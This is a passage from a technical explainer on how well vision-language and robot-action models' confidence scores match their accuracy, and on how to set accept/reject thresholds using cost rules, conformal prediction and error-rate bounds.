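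The same paper proposes BayesVLM, a correction that varies from case to case. It estimates how uncertain the weights in CLIP's last layers are, which gives each image and text a range of possible vectors instead of one. A wider range lowers the expected cosine and tends to make the answer less confident. BayesVLM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all seven datasets.

The correction does not always go in the same direction. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP was better calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a temperature near 0.5, which makes the scores more confident. Higher values quickly left it underconfident. In the traffic-light example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the confidence from 95% to 99.8%. Using the value of 1.55 from another CLIP model would move the scores in the wrong direction.

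### Newer encoders

In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended the measurements to newer encoders. They fitted each temperature on ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over several test sets. The table shows results for the larger models.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72% | 6% | 5% |
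| CLIP trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76% | 9% | 6% |
| DFN, ViT-L/14 | 78% | 7% | 4% |
| SigLIP, ViT-L/16 | 75% | 7% | 4% |
| ViTamin-L | 79% | 21% | 17% |

MetaCLIP and DFN are CLIP models trained on data filtered for quality. The filtering improved accuracy more reliably than it improved calibration. ViTamin-L, which has a different image encoder design, was the most accurate model in the table. It was also by far the worst calibrated, even after scaling, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would pick the model whose confidences are least usable as probabilities.

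Researchers disagree about how well temperature scaling works for SigLIP. *Language as a Label*, a 2025 study of everyday postures, states that a single temperature brings CLIP-style confidences closer to accuracy but works less well for SigLIP. It attributes this to SigLIP's training, which doesn't score the classes against each other. However, the study used only 285 photographs, and SigLIP's accuracy on them was 36.5%, little better than chance for three classes. In larger tests by Tu and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered SigLIP's ECE from 7% to 4% for the large model and from 8% to 5% for a smaller one, so SigLIP probably has no general weakness here.

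SigLIP's scores need to go through a softmax before such tests make sense, because SigLIP scores each class separately and the scores need not add up to 1 over a list. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) shows this with a method that adds classes to a set until their scores reach a required total. The average set held 568 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with SigLIP's own scores and about five after a softmax.

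### Why tuning a model spoils its calibration

Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned for a task. CoOp, a widely used version, learns them by minimising classification loss on a few labelled images per class. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the classes of 11 datasets into "base" classes used for tuning and new classes left out of it. They tuned CLIP on 16 images per base class with seven methods, then measured ECE on both groups.

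Tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. After tuning with CoOp, the average ECE was 2.95% on base classes and 13.84% on new ones. The worst calibration errors often came at high confidence, where a threshold would accept the answer. On new classes in DTD, the texture dataset, accuracy in the bin labelled 0.9 was about 42 percentage points below confidence.

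Wang and colleagues link overconfidence about new classes to the text vectors. In untuned CLIP, the vectors of the base and new classes lie close together. CoOp pulls them apart, and the further a new class ends up from the base classes, the more overconfident the model becomes about it. This is a correlation, but it led to a fix that works without images of the new classes.

No single temperature could correct confidences on both base and new classes. Fitting it on base classes lowered ECE on new classes only from 13.84% to 12.95%. Fitting it on new classes lowered their ECE to 7.56% but raised ECE on base classes from 2.95% to 13.05%. With ProDA, another tuning method, a temperature fitted on ImageNet's base classes raised ECE on its new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%.

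Their repair, Distance-Aware Calibration, gives each new class its own correction. Let *d(c)* be the average distance from the text vector of class *c* to the five nearest base-class vectors before tuning, and *d′(c)* the same distance after tuning. The method multiplies all raw scores for an image by

$$\gamma(\hat c)=\frac{e^{-d'(\hat c)}}{e^{-d(\hat c)}}=e^{\,d(\hat c)-d'(\hat c)}$$

where *ĉ* is the class that the tuned model predicts. If tuning increased that distance from 0.5 to 0.9, the factor would be 0.67, equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5. Base classes keep a factor of 1. For CoOp, the method halved ECE on new classes to 7.00% and left the base classes at 2.95%. For PromptSRC, a tuning method that had done less damage, it reduced ECE only from 3.84% to 3.63%.

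Other forms of tuning vary in how much they harm calibration. Tu and colleagues found that CoOp and PromptSRC left CLIP well calibrated in their tests after tuning on ImageNet, which fits the finding that miscalibration occurs mainly on new classes. FLYP, which updates both encoders with CLIP's original type of loss, increased calibration error, and the model remained overconfident after temperature scaling. LP-FT and WiSE-FT, which are designed to preserve the original model's robustness, increased the error slightly, but temperature scaling corrected it.

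*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* reports a similar contrast in federated training, where several devices improve a shared model without pooling their data. LoRA and DoRA, which train small additions to the network's weights, kept ECE lower than three prompt-tuning methods did over a wide range of temperatures.

### Tuning on each test image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each image, without using a label. It makes 63 altered copies of the image, which give 64 views with the original, and averages the model's predictions for the 10% of views on which it is most certain. It then changes the prompt to lower the average prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

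Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts CLIP's prompt to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. Over 11 datasets, Liang and colleagues found that TPT raised average accuracy from 63.95% to 65.19% but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.33% to 11.30%. To check whether inflated confidence caused the rise in ECE, they paired TPT's answers with untuned CLIP's confidence for the same images, and ECE dropped sharply.

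Researchers have proposed several fixes. C-TPT adds a term to the tuning loss that pushes the text vectors away from their common centre, and O-TPT pushes them towards right angles with one another. SaLS doesn't change the tuning, but afterwards shrinks the raw scores to the range they had in untuned CLIP. Liang and colleagues' method, CoTS, picks a temperature for each image so that the tuned model's top confidence matches the untuned model's as closely as possible across altered copies of the image.

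| Method | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.95% | 4.33% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% |
| TPT with C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% |
| TPT with O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% |
| TPT with SaLS | 65.20% | 9.94% |
| TPT with CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% |

O-TPT removes most of the added calibration error but also nearly all of the accuracy gain, so a user might as well leave CLIP untuned. CoTS keeps the accuracy gain because it changes the confidence after the model has chosen its answer. It needs no labels, but it matches its confidence to that of untuned CLIP, which is less well calibrated on some kinds of image, such as textures, where its ECE was 8.24%.

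Larger gains in accuracy can come with much larger increases in calibration error. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports results on four variants of ImageNet with difficult or unusual images. Untuned CLIP had an accuracy of 57.19% and an ECE of 4.97%. With TPS, another method that adapts the model to each test image, accuracy rose to 63.23% and ECE to 28.47%. For TPT, a temperature fitted on separate data reduced ECE from 12.09% to 6.74%, while the paper's own correction, which raises the entropy back towards its level in untuned CLIP, reduced it to 5.64%.

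### What the tests have in common

Nearly all these tests use a closed list of classes, and every image has exactly one correct label on the list. In the 35-model study, Tu and colleagues followed a common practice for two test sets that contain only some of ImageNet's classes: they removed the absent classes from the list before scoring. Nobody removes inapplicable labels for a camera at a crossing. The traffic light may be off or hidden behind a lorry, so that neither "green" nor "red" is true, and an ECE from a closed list doesn't measure the model's confidence in such cases. These tests also leave out images where several descriptions are true at once, such as a street with both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

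The published figures are averages over top answers, so they can hide large errors on one class, including a class that a safety rule may depend on. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If a model went from perfectly calibrated to completely wrong, at full confidence, on one class, ECE would rise by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

These tests also do not check a two-prompt list such as "green" against "red", where the score for one prompt depends heavily on the choice of the other. Temperatures carried over well from ten classes to many more, which is encouraging but does not establish that the same value suits two. Tu and colleagues also caution that their results may not transfer to object detection, where the system must locate objects in the picture. An engineer who wants to read a score of 0.9 as 90% at a particular crossing would still have to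 check it on labelled images from that crossing, including those where the light is unreadable.

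## Are the confidences of models that answer in words more reliable?

Models that answer in words are usually overconfident about images. In a broad test from 2025, most had an ECE above 25%. Special training has brought the average ECE of small models below 10%, although their confidence still depends little on the reasoning they write down. These tests use harder questions than the CLIP tests, so the ECE figures are not directly comparable.

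### Two ways to get a score

A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For a question such as "is the traffic light green?", an engineer can take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token and rescale them to add up to 1:

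$$s=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether a light is green, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.15 and other words the rest. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", or 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. A program that judges recordings of robots, for instance, can accept a run as successful when this score is above 0.8. Unlike a CLIP softmax, the score doesn't require a hand-picked rival prompt, because "no" covers every case in which the light isn't green, including a picture with no light.

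For longer answers, a common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* tokens the model wrote:

$$s=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

If the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. A low score can mean that the model is unsure what the image contains, or only that there are several ways to phrase the answer.

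The other approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) showed each model its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Between 4% and 11% of replies contained no whole number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". A controller would need a rule for these replies, such as abstaining. Stated confidence works with commercial models that return only text, but the number is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

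Research on text-only language models has not settled whether stated confidence or token probability is the better score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence did better and another in which token probabilities did better for less common questions. It shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare the two scores, even when the answers are the same.

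### How token probabilities go wrong

Token probabilities can be so close to 1 that they carry almost no information. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 everyday questions about photographs. Its confidence was almost constant at 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right, so a threshold could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The gap is approximate because Erol counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was instead underconfident when writing captions, with an ECE of 43.1%, probably in part because long captions contain many improbable tokens.

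Models can also lean towards "yes". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 questions about common ground between two speakers with different maps, each to be answered with a single "yes" or "no". When the model could see both maps, its ECE was 17.4% overall, but 9.4% where the right answer was "yes" and 40.3% where it was "no".

Part of that contrast would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model. If a model always answered "yes" with confidence 0.8 and was right 80% of the time, its ECE would be zero overall, but 20% on cases where the correct answer was "yes" and 80% on cases where it was "no". A more telling result is that the model's average confidence rose slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93, when the researchers hid one of the maps, even though the model had less information.

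A model may also answer from the question alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" regardless of the image. A language model that received no image was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five models that received the images.

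Three of those five models clearly used the X-ray, but they changed only about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped it for another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding. A high probability of "yes" may therefore partly reflect how plausible the named disease is in general. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the region a radiologist had marked.

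### Stated confidence across models and tasks

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the broad comparison mentioned above. They asked models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The tasks covered images, videos, factual questions and mathematics. The table shows some of the results on MMMU-Pro, which has picture questions from many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has problems from mathematics competitions.

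| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 4.7% | 56.0% | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 17.4% | 52.4% | 32.7% |
| o1 | 70.4% | 24.5% | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 32.1% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 39.2% | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 49.6% | 24.9% | 66.0% |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4.1's average confidence on MathVision was about 96%, while its accuracy was 43%.

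OpenAI's o3 was far better calibrated than the earlier o1, which had similar accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to o3's ability to work with the image while reasoning, whereas o1 reasons mainly in text. But o3 and o4-mini were the only models in the study with this ability, and both are closed models from OpenAI, so other differences in training could explain the result. Even o3 had an ECE of 24.2% on MathVista, another mathematics test.

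The same study also gave models identical problems as text and as images, for example a function as a formula or as a graph. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.8% with text and 35.3% with images, while GPT-4.1 had 0.7% and 11.1%. The models solved fewer problems from images but often stayed just as confident.

Prompting improved calibration a little. Xuan and colleagues had the model first describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then solve the problem with that rating in view. This lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 43.1% to 36.5% across all the two-form problems when they were shown as images.

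More recent models have the same tendency. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, match descriptions to pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes. Some descriptions were complete and others gave only one vague detail. In the hardest version, the model got no description and had to ask yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 87.5% of the time with a full description and 56.7% without one.

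Models tended to report lower confidence when they had less information, but their confidence was still too high. Overconfidence was worst when the description was vague or missing, which is when a controller most needs low scores. GPT-5.4 changed its answer six times. None of these changes corrected a mistake, yet its confidence rose by an average of 11 points. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

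Wang and Rambow also found that more accurate models almost always had lower ECE (rank correlation −0.96). When every model reports high confidence, the one that makes the fewest mistakes gets the lowest ECE, even if its confidence is no more informative. Release date is also a poor guide to how reliable a model's confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.103.

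### Training a model to report two confidences

A model can get a picture question wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to report a separate confidence for each. The model describes the image, reasons, answers, and then gives two whole numbers from 0 to 10. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these are *v* for seeing and *r* for reasoning. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

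$$\Phi=\frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If the model gives 0.2 for seeing and 1.0 for reasoning, the result is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the program makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely in future. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

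$$R=y-2\,(\Phi-y)^2-0.4\,(v-\tilde S)^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second is a Brier penalty on the overall confidence. A model that is right with probability *p* minimizes its expected penalty by reporting *p*, so the penalty encourages honest reporting. Without the last term, the reward is 0.98 for a right answer at confidence 0.9, −1.62 for a wrong answer at 0.9, and −0.18 for a wrong answer at 0.3.

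The last term trains the confidence in seeing. Nobody has labelled whether each image description is correct, so Xiao and colleagues use a substitute target, *S̃*. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities for its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They also measure the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. The raw score is the logarithm of the change minus the logarithm of the entropy.

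This target is only a rough guide to correctness. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, the raw score ranked a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The program also rescales the scores within each training batch, so a description with an average score gets a target of 0.5 whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. Training therefore teaches the model to use its confidence in seeing more to rank descriptions than to estimate how often they are correct.

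A final adjustment applies to attempts with below-average rewards. It increases the penalty by up to 10% on the parts of the description where visual certainty is low, and reduces it by up to 10% where certainty is high.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly mathematics. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-4B. RLCR is an earlier method that trains a single confidence score with a Brier penalty. The ranking column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

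| Version | Accuracy | Ranking | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.52 | 42.1% |
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.69 | 16.7% |
| RLCR with two confidences | 70.1% | 0.68 | 16.4% |
| Adding the target for seeing | 71.5% | 0.75 | 12.1% |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.76 | 9.8% |

Before training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so no threshold on it would have been much use. Most of the improvement came with RLCR. Splitting the confidence in two had almost no effect until the model also had a training target for visual perception.

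The average hides some poor results. On MMMU-Pro, the trained model's ECE was still 33.5%.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of problems, which made the problems impossible to answer. Average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original model and from 0.83 to 0.22 in the trained one. The trained model's confidence therefore depends strongly on whether there is an image.

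### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

In September 2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether these confidences also depend on the model's written description of the image and its reasoning. The researchers kept the question and image the same, replaced one part of what the model had written, and compared the probabilities it gave each confidence score before and after the change. They counted confidence as nearly unchanged if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

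For Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the image description left confidence nearly unchanged in about 40% of comparisons. After VL-Calibration, this share rose to 82–90%, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the reasoning affected confidence more, but the share of nearly unchanged cases also rose, from 18–23% to 34–48%.

This test alone doesn't prove a fault, since confidence should stay the same if the old and new descriptions are equally good. The researchers therefore ran two more tests on ten benchmarks. In one, they stopped the model from attending to its own written account and measured how far confidence fell. In the other, they compared the model's confidence when the account was sound with its confidence when the account contained a planted error, such as a wrong colour, a faulty calculation or a wrong answer. The table gives average drops on a scale from 0 to 1.

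| Model | ECE | Drop when its account is hidden | Drop for a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2% | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 11.6% | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2% | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 8.1% | −0.018 | 0.065 |

After training, hiding the whole account made the models slightly more confident on average. This is hard to interpret because the account is never fully hidden in normal use.

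The planted errors are stronger evidence, but those in the description or reasoning didn't change the final answer. A model that judged the answer directly from the image therefore had some reason to stay confident. This doesn't apply to the third of the test where the planted error was a wrong answer. Even if the trained 8B model's whole average drop of 0.065 came from that third, a wrong answer would have lowered its confidence by only about 0.20.

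After VL-Calibration, 57% of the model's written accounts contained phrases expressing doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but confidence did not systematically fall after these phrases.

These findings are compatible with a low ECE and with the missing-image test. A model can learn how often it succeeds on each kind of problem and report that rate without checking its work on the current one. It can also base its confidence directly on the image and question, which were still available in all these tests. Such a score can help separate easy cases from hard ones. But if a model that usually reads traffic lights correctly misreads one, its confidence may stay high even if its written account contains the mistake. The evidence comes from small open models and mainly from mathematics problems, so it may not apply to larger models or to simple visual checks.

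### Models that output robot actions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Some, such as OpenVLA, write each command as seven tokens, one for each dimension of movement, including the opening of the gripper. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the chosen tokens and test whether this average predicts success at the whole task.

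The average can hide doubt about one dimension. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh has 0.30, the score is still 0.86. The score also does not directly describe the final outcome, because token probabilities concern the next movement.

Zollo and Zemel ran four models in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. For OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply from the start of a task to about the halfway point, then levelled off or got worse. Midway, the robot has seen more of the scene, and confidence differs most between runs that will succeed and runs that will fail. Towards the end, a robot that has knocked over a bottle may still assign high confidence to its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

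Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, but confidence during failed runs stayed much too high, so ECE generally rose. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) adds that an average over a long run can hide a short period of uncertainty, which may be when the robot is about to make a mistake.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate a monitor that uses this timing. It stops the robot only if confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is near or touching an object. It would have stopped one run before the robot knocked over a wine bottle, but it would also have interrupted a successful grasp in another. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the monitor would be right.

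The wording of the instruction also affects confidence. Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini write 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The robot followed the original instruction, but its confidence score was the average across the rewordings. ECE, measured before the first movement, fell in five of six settings, by up to about 40% of its original value for OpenVLA, and rose slightly for another model, MolmoAct.

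Correcting each dimension of movement separately reduced ECE further, because ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. The correction passes each token probability through a sigmoid with its own fitted slope and offset, then averages the results. With 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing, this consistently gave a lower ECE than one correction for the overall score.

All these results come from simulation, with models already tuned to the tasks. The method also needs token probabilities, which some newer robot models do not produce because they generate continuous movements. *VLAConf* (2026) instead derives confidence from a model's internal representations, calibrates it on recorded successes and failures, and reports tests on real robots.

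## How is a threshold for accepting or rejecting a proposition chosen?

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to take the one that gives the highest accuracy on labelled images. Engineers can also calculate a threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake is, but this works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction and certified risk bounds guarantee a maximum error rate on new images even when the scores are poor, but each limits a different kind of error. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted propositions are false, an engineer needs at least 299 accepted test cases with no errors.

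### Picking the most accurate threshold

*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents NeuS-V, which checks whether an AI-generated video matches its prompt. NeuS-V breaks the prompt into propositions such as "cyclist turns" and asks a vision-language model whether each one is present in a few frames. The confidence score is the probability of the model's "yes" or "no".

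To set the threshold, Sharan and colleagues took captioned photographs from COCO and made false examples by pairing photographs with captions from other photographs. The model answered "yes" or "no" for each of the 40,000 pairs. They then tried every observed confidence score as a threshold and kept the one that classified the most pairs correctly.

With 40,000 pairs, chance shifts the measured accuracy by only about half a percentage point. One weakness of the method is that accuracy counts accepting a false proposition as no worse than rejecting a true one. Another is that random captions, as in CLIP's training, rarely come close to describing the image.

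The share of accepted propositions that are true also depends on how many propositions are true overall. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of true propositions and 5% of false ones. If half of all propositions are true, 95% of the accepted ones are true. If only one in 100 is true, that figure drops to 16%.

No threshold can make up for an uninformative score. Llama 3.2, one of the models that Sharan and colleagues tried, stayed overconfident after this procedure because its probabilities were heavily skewed. NeuS-V agreed less with human judgements when it used Llama 3.2 than when it used another model, InternVL2.

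In *Exploiting the relationship between visual and textual features in social networks*, Lucas, Tomás and Garcia-Rodriguez (2021) had CLIP assign Instagram photographs from New York to 205 kinds of place. They then checked 1,000 of the answers by hand, 100 for each of the ten most common labels.

| Threshold | Accepted | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 644 | 335 | 52% |
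| 0.6 | 507 | 270 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 264 | 137 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 158 | 89 | 56% |

For each threshold, the study calculated the ratio between the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. It suggested 0.6 as the best threshold, with a ratio of 1.34, although its results give 1.51 at 0.9. Neither threshold works well, since 44% of the accepted answers were wrong even at 0.9. The label mattered much more than the threshold. CLIP was right on 96% of the "skyscraper" images and on none of the "hospital" images.

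### Calculating thresholds from costs

A false acceptance is often much worse than a false rejection, as at the pedestrian crossing. Chow's rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. It is named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. The original version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the general version.

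Suppose the loss is 100 for a false acceptance, 10 for a false rejection, 1 for waiting and 0 for a correct decision. If the proposition is true with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) for accepting, 10*p* for rejecting and 1 for waiting.

| Probability that the light is green | Accept | Reject | Wait | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Wait |
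| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 1 | Accept |

Accepting is cheaper than waiting when 100(1 − *p*) < 1, so the accept threshold is 0.99. Rejecting is cheaper than waiting when 10*p* < 1, so the reject threshold is 0.10. In general,

$$\text{accept if } p>1-\frac{C_{\text{wait}}}{C_{\text{false accept}}},\qquad \text{reject if } p<\frac{C_{\text{wait}}}{C_{\text{false reject}}}$$

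The machine waits when *p* is between the two thresholds. This middle zone exists only if the loss from waiting is below a limit, which here is 100 × 10 / (100 + 10), or about 9.1. If the loss is greater than that, the machine should never wait, and should accept whenever *p* is above 0.91.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so costs of 1,000, 100 and 10 give the same thresholds. An engineer can also calculate the cost ratios implied by existing thresholds. If the crossing controller's accept threshold of 0.45 came from this rule, the cost of a false acceptance would be less than twice the cost of waiting. That ratio is implausible for a machine near traffic, so 0.45 would be a poor threshold for a calibrated probability.

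Costs can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver, where it is unclear what cost to assign to a wrong decision or an unnecessary handover. The rule also treats each image as a separate decision. A robot that waits and then sees almost the same image incurs the cost of waiting again.

The calculation is valid only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose propositions with a score of 0.99 are true only 95% of the time. Accepting 1,000 of them results in 50 false acceptances and a total loss of 5,000, while waiting each time would result in a loss of 1,000. The accept threshold should then be the higher score at which propositions are true 99% of the time, if there is one.

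An error of four percentage points is close to the average ECE that Liang and colleagues measured for OpenAI's CLIP, although the error at a score of 0.99 may be larger or smaller. An engineer can estimate that error by labelling images that score close to 0.99. If the proposition were true of 95% of such images, a sample of 100 would have only about a 4% chance of containing one error or none.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each threshold the probability falls. If the accept threshold is 0.8, the rule accepts a proposition whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters most near the two thresholds.

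*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also advises against the rule when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data, as every score from a vision-language model is. CLIP's softmax also leaves out the base rate, which *p* has to include.

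### Keeping a chosen share of the true propositions

Conformal prediction does not require calibrated scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual version, which returns a set of plausible labels for each image. The same calculation gives a threshold for a single proposition.

Suppose an engineer has ten photographs of green lights, and the model's scores for "the traffic light is green" are 0.31, 0.48, 0.62, 0.70, 0.77, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98. The engineer wants a threshold that accepts the proposition for at least 80% of green lights, so the permitted miss rate *α* is 0.2.

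1. Subtract each score from 1, so that a high number means a poor fit. The results run from 0.02 to 0.69.
2. Calculate the rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9.
3. Take the ninth smallest of the numbers from step 1, which is 0.52.
4. Accept a new image if 1 minus its score is at most 0.52, or in other words if its score is at least 0.48.

The ten scores divide the scale into 11 intervals. If the next green light comes from the same source as the first ten, its score is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals, apart from ties. Two intervals lie below 0.48, so the machine accepts the new green light with probability 9/11, or 82%. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any model.

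For a target of 90%, the rank is 10 and the threshold drops to the lowest score, 0.31. For 95%, the rank would be 11, but there are just 10 scores, so the only safe choice is to accept everything. A 95% target needs at least 19 green lights.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With the lowest of ten scores as the threshold, the machine accepts 91% of green lights on average, but about one calibration set in nine gives a threshold at which it accepts fewer than 80%. The acceptance rate varies less with larger calibration sets, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 500 examples.

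This method controls recall but not precision. Suppose 30% of images without a green light also score at least 0.31. If half of all images show a green light, about 75% of the accepted images will show one, so precision is about 75%. If only one image in ten shows a green light, precision falls to about 25%, although the machine still accepts 91% of the images with a green light.

A conformal threshold set on true cases is therefore more useful for rejecting than for accepting. If the machine rejects every image that scores below 0.31, it wrongly rejects about 9% of green lights on average. The engineer can set the accept threshold by applying the same method to images without a green light. With 99 such images, accepting only scores above their highest score limits false acceptances to an average of 1% of images without a green light. Precision, the share of accepted images that do show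 a green light, still depends on how often the light is green.

A threshold with high recall can have low precision. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary conformal prediction with CLIP kept about 95% of the correct labels, as intended, but the average set had 1.4 labels on the easiest dataset and 24.7 on the hardest. If a system accepted every label in the sets for the hardest dataset, fewer than 4% of its accepted propositions would be correct.

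Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, tested CLIP on 15 datasets and attributed part of this inefficiency to the difference between CLIP's training data and the new task. Their method adjusts the scores using the calibration images and the unlabelled new images together, and keeps the guarantee. Better scores make the sets smaller. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the guarantee would still hold but the sets would be useless.

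### Certifying the error rate of accepted propositions

A safety rule usually needs to limit the share of accepted propositions that are false. This share equals 1 minus precision, and it is also the selective risk if only acceptances count as decisions. An engineer can estimate it by counting errors among accepted calibration images, but a count of zero may be due to chance.

An upper confidence bound allows for luck. Suppose a threshold accepts *n* independent calibration images and *k* of them are errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound *b* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only *δ*:

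$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most *b* with a confidence of at least 1 − *δ*. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = *δ*. To certify an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

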